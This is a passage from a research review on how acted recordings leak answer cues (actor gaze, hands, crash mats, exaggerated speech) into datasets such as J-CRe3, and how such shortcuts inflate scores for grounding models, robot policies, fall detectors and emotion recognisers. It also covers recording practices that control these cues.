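- **Target selection.** Qwen3-VL itself wrote the descriptions of the pictures, and another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the instructions from those descriptions. The targets may therefore be the things that Qwen3-VL tends to notice, which would give it an advantage in finding them again.
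- **Traces of the actor.** An object in the actor's hand may have been more likely to enter the description, and so to become the target.

These causes can overlap. A mug may be prominent because the actor turned towards it, and Qwen3-VL may have described it because it was prominent. Cecchinato and colleagues designed JAG-D to measure how much conversation helps, so they don't test which cause is responsible.

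GLIP and MDETR each found only 2 of the 58 omitted objects, even though both were trained on data that included J-CRe3 and so had a chance to learn from the actors. Their low scores are some evidence against a strong cue from the actors that any model could use. But this evidence is also inconclusive, because both models work by matching phrases to boxes, and an instruction such as "pass" has no noun to match.

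The conversation may also contain cues. Some conversations in JAG-D were written so that they would not help identify the object, but giving them to Qwen3-VL still raised its accuracy on those items from 62% to 74%. Cecchinato and colleagues suggest that these conversations contain useful details about positions and attributes. Someone who writes a conversation with a particular mug in mind may well mention that mug more than the others.

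A few additions would help separate the causes. The centre-box baseline would show how often the target is the most central object, and the hand-contact baseline how often it is in the actor's hand. Descriptions from a different model would remove Qwen3-VL's advantage. The most thorough change would be to choose the target at random from all the objects that fit the instruction, before anyone writes the conversation. With two identical mugs, each would be the target half the time, regardless of which one the actor was holding. The expected score without the conversation would then be no higher than 50%, even for a model that used prominence or cues from the actor.

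## What models learn from acted recordings

If actor cues appear only in the test pictures, a model trained on other data may happen to follow them. Its score will be too high, but the model will be no worse. If the cues are in the training pictures too, training rewards the model for following them. It may then learn to look for the actor's hand instead of comparing the cups, and will do the same in a real kitchen.

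J-CRe3 could have both faults, because Ueda and colleagues used acted recordings for training as well as testing.

### What fine-tuning on J-CRe3 changed

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular kind of data. Ueda and colleagues fine-tuned a larger and a smaller version of a model called MDETR, first on captioned photographs, some with Japanese captions, and then on J-CRe3. They tested each version before and after the J-CRe3 stage.

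| Test | Larger, before | Larger, after | Smaller, before | Smaller, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J-CRe3, Recall@1 | 94/407 (0.231) | 167/407 (0.410) | 87/407 (0.214) | 137/407 (0.337) |
| J-CRe3, Recall@10 | 171/407 (0.420) | 205/407 (0.504) | 164/407 (0.403) | 208/407 (0.511) |
| Captioned photographs, Recall@1 | 0.675 | 0.215 | 0.671 | 0.222 |

The researchers added the extra stage because MDETR had learned from pictures that a photographer took on purpose, while a head camera often shows blurred or partly hidden objects. The gain on J-CRe3 could come from getting used to such pictures, from learning the actors' habits, or from both. The steep fall on photographs doesn't help distinguish these explanations, since either kind of specialisation could cause it.

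The larger model may have learned more than how to detect objects better. Before the J-CRe3 stage, it had a correct box in its top ten but not in first place for 77 references, and afterwards for only 38. So about half of its 73 extra first-place hits reflect better choices among boxes it could already draw. An actor's hand would help with those choices, but the model may also have learned which of the laboratory's objects people tend to ask for. For the smaller model, the number of references with a correct box in the top ten but not in first place hardly changed, from 77 to 71, and nearly all of its gain came from objects it had previously missed.

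A researcher could separate these explanations by training two models on the same J-CRe3 frames with different requests. One set would ask for the object the actor was responding to. The other would ask for an object chosen at random from the visible ones that the master mentions anywhere in the dialogue. The same person should write both sets, so that they differ only in the choice of object. The blur, room and hands would then be the same for both models, but the hands would indicate the requested object only in the first set.

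The researcher would test each model on held-out frames with both kinds of request. Made-up results might look like this:

| Training | Test: the actor's object | Test: a random object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| J-CRe3 frames, the actor's object | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| J-CRe3 frames, a random object | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The scores are best compared within a column, because one kind of request may be harder than the other. In the right-hand column, where the hand doesn't help, the rise from 0.20 to 0.33 shows how much a model gains from adapting to home video. The model trained on the actor's object saw the same pictures but reaches only 0.27 there, while it scores highest in the left-hand column. This difference would be good evidence that it had learned the actor's habits, because the two J-CRe3 rows would be about equal if it had only adapted to the video.

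### The actor's hand and the robot's own gripper

If an informed actor is holding a small cup, the master probably asked for that cup. A robot may have picked the cup up by mistake, so the fact that it is holding the cup is not evidence of what the master wanted. A model trained on acted video could treat the two cases alike. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many methods for training robots on head-camera video of people, where human hands appear roughly where the robot's grippers will be.

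Let *R* be the referent and *A* the cup that the hand takes. P(*R* | *A*) is the probability of *R* given that someone who may know the referent was seen taking *A*. P(*R* | do(*A*)) is the probability of *R* when taking *A* was imposed without knowledge of the referent. The "do" means that the action can affect what happens next but is not evidence about what came before.

Suppose the words leave a robot unsure. It gives the biggest of four cups a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. In the training video, the actor took the right cup 94% of the time and each wrong one 2% of the time. The robot now picks up one of the smaller cups, S, by mistake. If the model interprets this as it would an actor's grasp, Bayes' rule gives

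P(*R* = S | *A* = S) = (0.2 × 0.94) / (0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.92.

The robot's mistake has led the model to assign a probability close to 1 to the robot having been right. The correct value is P(*R* = S | do(*A* = S)) = 0.2, the same as before the grasp.

The false belief can persist after a correction. Suppose the master says "no" to 90% of wrong cups and, through a misunderstanding, to 5% of right ones. After a "no", the misled model still gives S a probability of 0.40 and the biggest cup 0.30, so it would keep S. A model that had not counted its own grasp as evidence would give S about 0.01 and the biggest cup 0.49.

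Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts the prize with certainty, though the real chance is one half.

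They also modelled an expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time. The model then played 20 rounds without being given this information. When it counted its own earlier choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they show. In one of those two, it chose the same wrong machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

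More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues note that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would still reflect the expert's hidden knowledge. They propose letting the model act during training while an expert shows what the expert would have done instead. In the kitchen, if the model took the small cup, the expert would still point to the biggest.

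Self-delusion matters little when other evidence already shows which object the master means. A model that can interpret "the biggest cup" and has all four cups in view can identify the cup from that alone, so its own grasp adds no evidence, correct or misleading. The risk is greater when the master doesn't mention the object, as often happens in J-CRe3.

A robot's gripper also looks different from a human hand, so a model may not apply shortcuts it learned from hands to grippers. Some of the methods that Wang and colleagues review would reduce this protection by converting video of people into video of a robot.

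### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A model can also learn the wrong rule when it has all the information it needs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a model that learns to drive by copying a person. The model's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. But the light is an effect of braking, so a model that follows this rule on the road won't start braking for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered during training, the model has to rely on its view of the road, and it drives better.

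De Haan and colleagues trained models to imitate experts at simple control tasks and video games, and gave some of them an extra input showing the expert's previous action. All the models predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept out of training. When the models had to act for themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never caught up. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving study in which a model that could see the car's past path predicted held-out recordings better than one that couldn't, but had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

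In acted video, the actor's hand is on the cup because the actor understood the request, just as a brake light is on because the driver braked. J-CRe3's held-out dialogues wouldn't reveal that a model relied on the hand, since the actors in them also knew the answers. If the request is "fill the biggest cup", the model could have learned the right rule from the words and the cups. If the request omits the object and the conversation doesn't settle which one is meant, the actor knew something from the script that the model cannot infer, which is closer to the case that Ortega and colleagues describe.

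### Shortcuts in robot policies

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Most current policies learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot, so the images can reveal what that person knows, much as they do in J-CRe3.

A policy might neglect the instruction because the picture often gives much of the same information. Identifying one of four equally likely cups takes 2 bits of information. If the picture shows the right cup in a hand 60% of the time and otherwise gives no clue, the instruction is needed only in the other 40% of cases, so it adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits on average. *APT* (2026) proves more generally that if the picture leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, a model that ignores the instruction can get within ε of the best possible training loss. The paper argues that training will tend towards that model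 because it is simpler.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a robot policy to rely on a shortcut. With one camera, they recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a bag of tissues on a plate. With another, they recorded 20 of the arm putting a bag of snacks there. Both bags were always on the table. They fine-tuned π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on these recordings and then swapped the cameras. The policy succeeded in only 20% of trials. It often chose the bag that had been paired with the camera in training instead of the one named in the instruction. The researchers rated this tendency at 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut.

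Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) provide a closer parallel to J-CRe3 in *PerturBot*. Their robot has a camera on its wrist, and in the demonstrations the target fills that camera's view because the operator is reaching for it. They fine-tuned a newer policy, π0.5, to put a named object in a named container. They ran 50 trials with a different object near the wrist camera and 50 in which they made the gripper close on nothing.

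| Training | Task success | Took the nearby object | Lifted after an empty grasp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| 500 demonstrations, no wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Demonstrations plus data aimed at the shortcuts | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Doubling the number of demonstrations improved task success slightly but barely changed either fault, because the new recordings contained the same cues. The empty grasps resemble the case of the robot with the wrong cup. In the demonstrations, the gripper always lifted after closing, so the policy continued as if the grasp had succeeded.

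Models trained on the same data can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own angle. When the angles were swapped, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, never did, but it succeeded at the right task in only 10% of trials. A finding that MDETR does or doesn't follow the actors in J-CRe3 would therefore be weak evidence about other models.

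### Training a model not to use the cue

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test cases into groups, such as frames where the actor holds the correct cup and frames where the actor holds no cup, and report the score for the group where the model does worst. In the earlier four-cup example, both models averaged 0.70, but worst-group accuracy was 0.25 for the model that followed the hand and 0.70 for the model that followed the words.

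Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to do better on the group where it performs worst, by increasing the weights of groups on which it has been doing badly. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the method needs a group label for every training and validation example, which researchers often don't have, and a low training loss on a small group doesn't guarantee good test results for that group. J-CRe3 has 1,306 direct references for training. If the actor was holding the wrong object in 5% of them, that group would have about 65 references, few enough for a large model to memorise.

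Group labels also require someone to recognise the cue. A hand on a cup is easy to label, but an actor who knows the script may turn towards the cup before the master speaks. An annotator could easily miss this cue and put the frame in the group without one.

#### Rebalancing the recordings

Researchers can instead change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Suppose the actor is touching an object in 1,000 frames, and that object is the referent in 700 of them. If each frame has four plausible objects, the touched one should be the referent only a quarter of the time. A researcher who deleted frames to reach that rate would keep the 300 in which the touched object is not the referent and only 100 of the other 700. This would remove 60% of the frames, a large loss for a dataset that is already small.

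Writing new requests for randomly chosen objects, as in the training comparison above, keeps all the frames. Nobody needs to know what the cue is, because a random choice breaks the link with the hand, the head and the size of the object at once. But the new requests no longer belong to a natural conversation. Requests that omit the object are especially hard to replace, because the listener has to be able to work out the new object from what people said earlier.

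Xing and colleagues broke the link between camera and task by adding recordings of a third object filmed from both cameras. The shortcut rating fell from 0.6 to 0, and success with swapped cameras rose from 20% to 75%. Adding artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position worked less well, with a rating of 0.15 and 55% success. Both methods depended on knowing that the camera was the cue. More variety alone can reduce success. When the team increased the number of viewpoints in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

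#### Editing the pictures

Liu and colleagues added distracting objects to the wrist camera's pictures, away from the gripper's path. With this change alone, the robot took the wrong object in 36% of trials, down from 68%. When they put the distractors anywhere, including in the gripper's path, task success fell slightly below the original policy's, because the recorded movement was no longer correct for the edited picture. To address the empty grasps, they added recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did. But they note that a robot can't learn from new labels how to recover from a mistake if nobody recorded a recovery.

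Editing is simpler for reference resolution because the answer is a bounding box rather than a movement. A researcher could put a small cup in the actor's hand, leave the biggest cup on the table and keep the original answer. The researcher would still have to know that the hand was the cue, and the model might learn to spot edited pictures.

#### Searching for the cue, or hiding it

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy works even when no one knows in advance which input is misleading. It trains one policy that can use any subset of the inputs, then finds the best subset by letting the policy act or by asking an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. With 10 inputs, there are 1,024 subsets. The method also requires the picture to be broken down into separate factors, such as "hand position" and "cup size", and either an expert or a safe place to make mistakes.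 *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids testing subsets by assuming that the misleading input is the previous action, which makes the method simpler but limits it to that cue.

Gerigk and colleagues tried to make the cue harder to use by training a second network to predict the task from the visual features, while training the policy's visual part to make those predictions fail. For π0, this reduced attempts at the wrong task from 99% to 0% and raised success with swapped angles from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, the method failed in one of three training runs, which still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. Average success on the original pairings also fell, from 66% to 45%.

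The method needs a task label for every recording. The researchers also used results from the swapped pairings to decide how strongly to apply it, so they needed test cases without the cue before they could remove the cue. The method would be hard to use on J-CRe3, where the model has to find the cup in the picture and needs the visual details that identify it.

Making a model rely more on words can also expose a different shortcut. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that had learned to associate the word "red" with moving down, and did so even when the red object was at the top. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) therefore distinguishes two routes from instruction to movement, and strengthens the one that passes through the picture while weakening the direct one. A model that no longer follows the actor's hand could have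 a similar problem with J-CRe3 because of its single room. For example, it might look for "the tape" wherever the tape usually was.

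## How scores on acted data compare with scores on real events

Ueda and colleagues tested a model on household requests using only acted dialogues, so their results can't show how it would do on video from a working robot. Researchers in other fields have tested models on both acted and real events and often found large gaps between the two scores.

Such a gap can have at least three causes. A performance may contain a cue that reveals the label, as when an actor playing a robot reaches for the right cup. Performers may exaggerate or all act in much the same way, which makes acted events easier to recognise than real ones. The acted and real recordings also usually differ in other ways, such as the people's ages, the sensors and the rooms. Only the first cause is suspected in J-CRe3, so gaps from other fields do not show how much an actor's gaze or grasp inflates a J-CRe3 score.

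The causes can also cancel out. Suppose a model scores 0.41 on acted video, and 0.10 of that comes from using the actor's hand as a cue. The model would lose that 0.10 on a robot's video, but if the robot's camera is steadier than a person's head and this raises the score by 0.10, the model would still score 0.41. The two scores would match even though the cue had inflated the acted one.

### Falls

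A fall detector uses a worn sensor or a camera to call for help when someone falls. Real falls are hard to record. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues estimate that capturing 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. So developers usually ask healthy volunteers to fall on purpose, often onto a mattress or crash mat.

*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012) tested 13 published detectors on 29 real falls, most of them by nine patients. The detectors apply fixed rules to the signal from a motion sensor worn at the waist or trunk. A typical rule counts a sharp impact followed by a lying posture as a fall. On average, the detectors caught 57% of the real falls, though their developers had often reported 100% on simulated ones.

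Even the 57% average overstates how well the detectors worked. For two of them, the researchers set thresholds to catch every real fall, and these two also raised false alarms in over 80% of the periods of ordinary activity. If the average includes these two, as it seems to judging by the published tables, the other 11 detectors caught only about 49% of the real falls on average.

The detector with the best balance between missed falls and false alarms caught 24 of the 29 real falls (83%). It had caught all 240 simulated falls in its developers' own test. The 95% interval for the 83% runs from about 65% to 92%, and it should be wider because several falls came from the same patients. Some of the drop may come from how the detector was selected rather than from acting. The developers had compared 21 detectors on the simulated falls, and Bagalà and colleagues chose the one that did best. The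 winner of such a comparison tends to do somewhat worse on any new data, simulated or real.

This detector mainly missed low-impact falls, such as those onto a bed or against a wall. Other detectors failed because they relied on the person ending up lying down, and some patients had landed on their knees or against a table. The volunteers' falls had evidently been too uniform.

#### Training on real falls

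Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, compared six methods that learn from examples instead of using fixed rules. They used 465 simulated falls by 14 people and 150 real falls by 54 people, all recorded with a sensor at the waist or lower back. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of falls caught):

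F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Trained and tested on simulated falls | Trained on simulated, tested on real | Trained and tested on real falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Most of the loss came from missed falls. WEASEL's precision on real falls was still 0.85, but its recall dropped from 0.95 to 0.24.

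The right-hand column helps to separate the causes. Mantis lost 0.48 when the test falls were real, and training on real falls recovered 0.33 of that. The other 0.15 can't be due to training on acted falls. Real falls may be harder to recognise, and there were fewer of them to train on. The 0.33 isn't purely an effect of acting either, because the real training falls also came from the same kind of sensor and similar people as the test falls.

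FallLM provides more direct evidence about the performances because people can read the patterns it learns. In the simulated data, all 20 of the patterns that FallLM linked most strongly to falls included a peak of more than 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity, while in the real data some had peaks between 1.8 and 2.5 times. A detector trained only on the simulated falls will therefore tend to miss the gentler real ones.

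More realistic simulation might help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on laboratory falls that copied the most common circumstances of real ones. The detector caught 8 of 10 real falls, but with so few falls, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%.

#### Staged falls on video

Staged and real videos can also differ in room and camera. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on one staged collection at a time and tested it on real accidents. F1 for falls dropped from 1.00 to 0.59 with one collection and from 0.73 to 0.17 with another.

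They also tested a model trained on the largest collection, CMDFall, on six other staged collections:

| Test videos | Type | F1 for falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMDFall, new people | Staged | 0.93 |
| CaucaFall | Staged | 0.80 |
| Le2i | Staged | 0.79 |
| GMDCSA24 | Staged | 0.61 |
| Accident videos | Genuine | 0.52 |
| UP-Fall | Staged | 0.21 |
| EDF | Staged | 0.10 |
| OCCU | Staged | 0.00 |

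The model did worse on three of the staged collections than on the real falls. A change of people, room and camera can therefore lower scores at least as much as the change from staged to real falls. The lowest scores are rough, since EDF contains only 40 falls and OCCU only 30, and furniture or other objects partly hide the falls in OCCU.

Staged falls don't seem to be inherently easier to recognise either. Schneider and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, without training it on any of these videos. It scored 0.68 on the genuine accidents and higher on only one of the seven staged collections. The specialised models' near-perfect scores therefore depended heavily on training and testing within the same collection.

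Variety in the training videos helped. A model trained on all eight staged collections scored 0.61 on the accidents. One trained on 12,000 computer-generated clips, with over a thousand settings and no human performers, scored 0.64.

A shortcut cue could still contribute to these gaps. Schneider and colleagues note that staged recordings show healthy actors falling with safety equipment and standing up straight afterwards. If a crash mat appears only in the clips with falls, a model can learn to look for the mat. This would closely resemble the fault suspected in J-CRe3, since the mat is there only because someone knew a fall was coming. The published scores don't show whether any model did this.

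Performers' behavior can also lower a score. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), performers in a laboratory had to get up within seconds of falling. As a result, the model, which had not been trained on such recordings, mistook several falls for deliberate movements.

### Emotion in speech

Many collections of emotional speech consist of actors saying set sentences in an angry, sad or happy voice. Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, in *Desperately Seeking Emotions*, examined whether a program that recognises an actor's anger would also recognise a frustrated customer's. They extended the comparison in *How to find trouble in communication* (2003), using three sets of German recordings:

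- One experienced actor produced 1,240 neutral turns and 96 angry ones, for which he imagined that a computer system was malfunctioning.
- Nineteen less experienced people each read out 50 neutral and 50 angry sentences.
- Twenty-four users in a Wizard-of-Oz study tried to make appointments with a system that kept misunderstanding them according to a fixed plan.

The program classified each word by features such as pitch, loudness, length and nearby pauses.

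| Speakers | Neutral or unmarked words classified correctly | Angry or marked words classified correctly | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One actor | 95.6% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| 19 readers | 82.0% | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 24 users | 75.4% | 70.6% | 73.0% |

The published overall accuracies are 95.4%, 77.4% and 73.2%. The actor's figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right for 94% of his words. The averages in the table fall in the same order as the overall accuracies, but they weight neutral and non-neutral words equally, so guessing would score 50%.

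Scores fell 21 points from the actor to the users, but about 17 of those points were lost between the actor and the readers, who were also performing. The remaining 4 points, between the readers and the users, are hard to interpret because the labels mean different things. In the performed recordings, every word in an angry sentence counted as angry. For the users, annotators marked words with unusual delivery, such as strong emphasis or a pause in the middle of the word. The program's task with the users' speech was therefore to detect unusual delivery, which isn't always a sign of anger.

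The test was also easy, because the program was trained on all the other words in the same set of recordings, including words by the same speaker. In their earlier paper, Batliner and colleagues also tested a neural network on readers and users whose speech was not in its training data. Scores then no longer fell steadily from actor to readers to users, which they attribute to large differences between individual speakers.

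There is better evidence that the performances were uniform. In the earlier paper, the actor expressed anger mostly by lengthening an important word, and the readers mostly by speaking louder. The users varied their voices in many more ways. They could also show annoyance without changing their voices, for example by repeating themselves or insulting the system.

The performed recordings also contained a possible shortcut cue, because the angry sentences were worded differently from the neutral ones. Using only the words' grammatical classes, such as noun or verb, the program averaged 61% for the actor and 62% for the readers. But it averaged 66% for the users, so this cue doesn't explain why the scores on performed speech were higher.

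#### Newer comparisons

*MAJIC* (2026) reports a gap of about the same size with newer methods. One classifier was right about 85% of the time for professional actors and 65% for people without training. Another system's accuracy dropped from 88% to 44%. The actors' pitch varied over a much wider range, which suggests they exaggerated.

But a change of speakers can cause a drop this large even when everyone is acting. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven published model configurations on three collections of acted speech. They first let the same actors appear in the training and test sets, as is common, and then tested on actors left out of training. Accuracy fell by 7 to 63 points. The largest drop, from 88% to 25%, was on a collection with only four speakers, where guessing would score 14%.

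Each actor in these collections performs all the emotions, so recognising the speaker doesn't reveal the emotion. Training on a particular actor's angry speech does help a model, though. Some of the original procedures also put altered copies of the same recording in both the training and test sets, and this leakage probably accounts for part of the drop.

A change in acting style can also affect scores. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) used a collection in which ten actors perform both scripted and improvised scenes. A model trained on the scripted scenes recognised 51.3% of the emotions in the improvised ones, choosing from four emotions. When the researchers trained on both kinds of scene and tested on new actors, accuracy was 67.1%. They call the improvised scenes natural, but the actors were still portraying a requested emotion, and the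 emotions tended to be more intense than in the scripted scenes.

Other collections don't show a consistent advantage for scripted or improvised speech. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) found that scripted speech was better for training, while earlier research on the ten-actor collection had found the opposite.

### Mimed actions

Acting can also remove cues. Someone miming a basketball shot has no ball, hoop or court, so a model has to recognise the movement itself. Weinzaepfel and Rogez used mimed clips for this purpose in an earlier dataset, Mimetics.

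Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the MIME benchmark for *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* They recorded two actors' movements and transferred them to animated figures, producing 86 clips of 47 kinds of action. For comparison, they collected 47 ordinary videos of the same actions with the usual objects and places.

The six models tested got nearly all the ordinary videos right when choosing from four answers. On mimed clips with a blank background, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got only 52.3% right, compared with 99.6% for people. The drop from ordinary to mimed videos could have several causes, because the mimed clips lack objects and scenery and show an animated figure instead of a real person.

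Cho and colleagues could isolate the effect of the scenery by changing the background behind the same movement. These are the results when models and people had to name the action without a list of answers:

| Background | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 17/86 (19.8%) | 10/86 (11.6%) | 89.5% |
| Matching, such as a basketball court | 44/86 (51.2%) | 34/86 (39.5%) | 89.2% |
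| Misleading, such as a living room | 11/86 (12.8%) | 3/86 (3.5%) | 93.4% |

A matching background gave Gemini 27 more correct answers. The figure, the movement and the camera angle were the same, so the background must have made the difference. The cause is less clear in the comparisons of falls and emotional speech, because several things differ at once.

The size of the effect is less certain. A program scored answers by how similar their wording was to the correct one, and it sometimes accepted a related action, such as a baseball swing for a pitch. A model that guessed the sport from the background might therefore get credit without recognising the movement. People scored highly partly because the researchers kept a recording only if at least two of three authors gave the finished clip the same label. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what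 current models can do.

In MIME, only the ordinary videos contain the helpful cue, which is the reverse of the problem suspected in J-CRe3. Cho and colleagues also had Gemini describe the movements before answering. In 80% of its mistakes, Gemini had described the movement wrongly, and in 15% it had described it correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. Its main difficulty was therefore recognizing what the body was doing, which the scenery in ordinary videos had made largely unnecessary.

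## Recording and reporting so that the cue is controlled

Dataset makers can control actors' cues before the actors meet, during filming, when choosing test items and when publishing. Early controls usually take more work because they change what happens in the room, but they can prevent faults that nobody can fix later. For example, if an actor turns to the biggest cup before the master speaks, there may be no cue-free frame left to test on.

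### Before recording: what the actor knows

The most obvious control is to keep the script and the goal from the robot actor. Wollowski and colleagues did this in their block game, in which a website pairs up two users. The "human" player knows the goal, such as sorting the blocks in a certain way, and directs the other player with commands and mouse clicks. The "robot" player is the only one who can move or flip the blocks, but can't reply and doesn't know the goal, so can act ahead of an instruction only by guessing.

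The barrier in their laboratory version leaves only the robot player's hands and arms visible, to remove non-verbal cues other than gestures. It hides glances and turns of the head from anyone on the other side, but hand movements can still reveal the answer. It would also not change what a camera on the actor's own head records, so for a dataset like J-CRe3, withholding the goal is more useful.

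Wollowski and colleagues looked for signs that secrecy had failed. One person could open two browser windows and play both roles, or two players could sit in the same room and talk. The researchers therefore calculated a communication effort score for each game, weighting words at 80% and gestures at 20%, each relative to the average. They removed games that scored below 0.5 and games in which the players had completed less than 80% of the task. This left 127 of more than 200 games.

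A similar check would work for acted video. The dataset maker counts how often the robot actor moves towards the right object before the master has said anything to identify it. If this happens more often than chance and context would explain, the actor probably has another source of information. The master may be glancing at the object, much as Clever Hans's questioners leaned and nodded, or the actor may know the request from a failed first take. A retake therefore needs a different target.

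Duarte and colleagues controlled when their actor learned what to do, and gave the instructions through an earpiece so that the three people at the table couldn't know which of the six actions was next. They randomized the order to keep the actor from adjusting posture in advance, and every trial began and ended with the ball in the same place. The actor performed 120 trials, with 17 to 24 of each action.

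In a household recording, the master should wear the earpiece. A computer picks one of the cups at random just before the take and tells the master, who asks for it in their own words. The robot actor then learns which cup is the target only from the request. The random choice also stops the crew from unintentionally lighting the target better than the other cups.

None of this helps once the actor has understood the request, because the actor then knows the answer, and that knowledge produces the cue. Duarte and colleagues' actor had no advance knowledge and was told to behave as normally as possible, yet viewers could still tell the direction from the eyes alone 85% of the time. The cue can also appear before the sentence ends. In an experiment described in *The effect of linguistic and visual salience in visual world studies*, people who heard "Put the cube inside the can" looked only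 at containers of the right size as soon as they heard "inside".

Withholding the script therefore keeps the actor's advance knowledge out of the frames before the first informative word. This is still useful because splitting the data by timing then gives an early group free of that knowledge. The actor can still guess from context, but a robot could do the same.

The main drawback of using an actor who hasn't read the script is less control over the dialogue. The robot in J-CRe3 also speaks, so the actor playing it would have to improvise its lines. Some planned references would disappear, and the actor would sometimes fetch the wrong thing. A dataset maker should keep those mistakes, because they are cases where the actor's hand goes to an object other than the correct one.

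### During recording: the body and the camera

#### Holding still

A director can ask the robot actor to face a neutral mark and stay still until the master has finished speaking. Laurinavichyute, Ziubanova and Lopukhina (2024), in *Eye-Movement Suppression in the Visual World Paradigm*, tested whether people can follow a stricter instruction, to avoid looking at whatever a narrator is mentioning. Their 159 participants listened to short stories while looking at four pictures of the characters and the setting. The probability of looking at the mentioned picture was 58% for participants who simply listened and 18% for those given the instruction, and comprehension remained high.

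So people can hold back most of these looks, but not all. The 18% includes cases in which someone was already looking at the picture when the word began, so it somewhat overstates the failures. The participants had their chins on a rest, so the study didn't test whether their heads would have turned. A head is probably easier to keep still than the eyes, and a head camera registers only head movement, so the instruction may work better for head-camera video than the 18% suggests.

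The extra recording time is modest. If the actor spent one second returning to the mark for each of J-CRe3's 2,131 utterances, this would add about 36 minutes to the dataset's three hours of video. The bigger drawback is a stiffer conversation, particularly if the master expects a nod or a glance in reply.

#### Moving the camera off the actor's head

A fixed camera doesn't follow anyone's head, so the target no longer drifts to the middle of the picture or grows as the actor approaches. J-CRe3 already has video from four fixed ceiling cameras, but Ueda and colleagues didn't annotate it, so someone would have to draw the boxes. The ceiling cameras also show the actor's whole body and which way it is facing. A camera on a stand at a robot's height wouldn't show this if the actor stayed out of shot until the request ended, but its video would lack the movement and blur of a robot driving around.

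In virtual reality, researchers can move the camera after the recording. Deichler and colleagues can do this because they saved the layout of each simulated room and generated the final pictures from it. A researcher could keep the viewpoint from just before the request and show later events from there. But the rooms and objects are simulated, so a good score wouldn't show how well the model would perform in a real kitchen.

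Mounting the camera on a real robot removes the human head and hands, but the hidden operator still understands the request and must keep the robot from moving until the sentence ends. Hiding the operator also takes work. *NatSGD (2024)*, a dataset of people commanding a remotely controlled robot, describes pilot tests in which participants could connect the sounds of keys and mouse clicks with the robot's actions. The researchers masked the sounds with random clicks, but pilot participants still suspected that someone was in control. In the final version, no participant suspected this.

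Recording with a robot would also take longer, about six days for each day of recording with people, at the rates Sermanet and colleagues measured.

#### Making the cue disagree with the answer

A director can also leave the cue in the picture but make it point to the wrong object. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did this in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2026), with 1,360 photographs of a man looking at one of two to four objects on a table. In some photographs, he turned his head however he liked. In others, he pointed his head at the object he was looking at, or kept his head still and moved only his eyes to another object. He looked at the ceiling before each change of head position, so that one pose would not carry over into the next.

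The models had to name the object he was looking at. These are the results when he turned his head naturally, with people's results from a similar pilot set:

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
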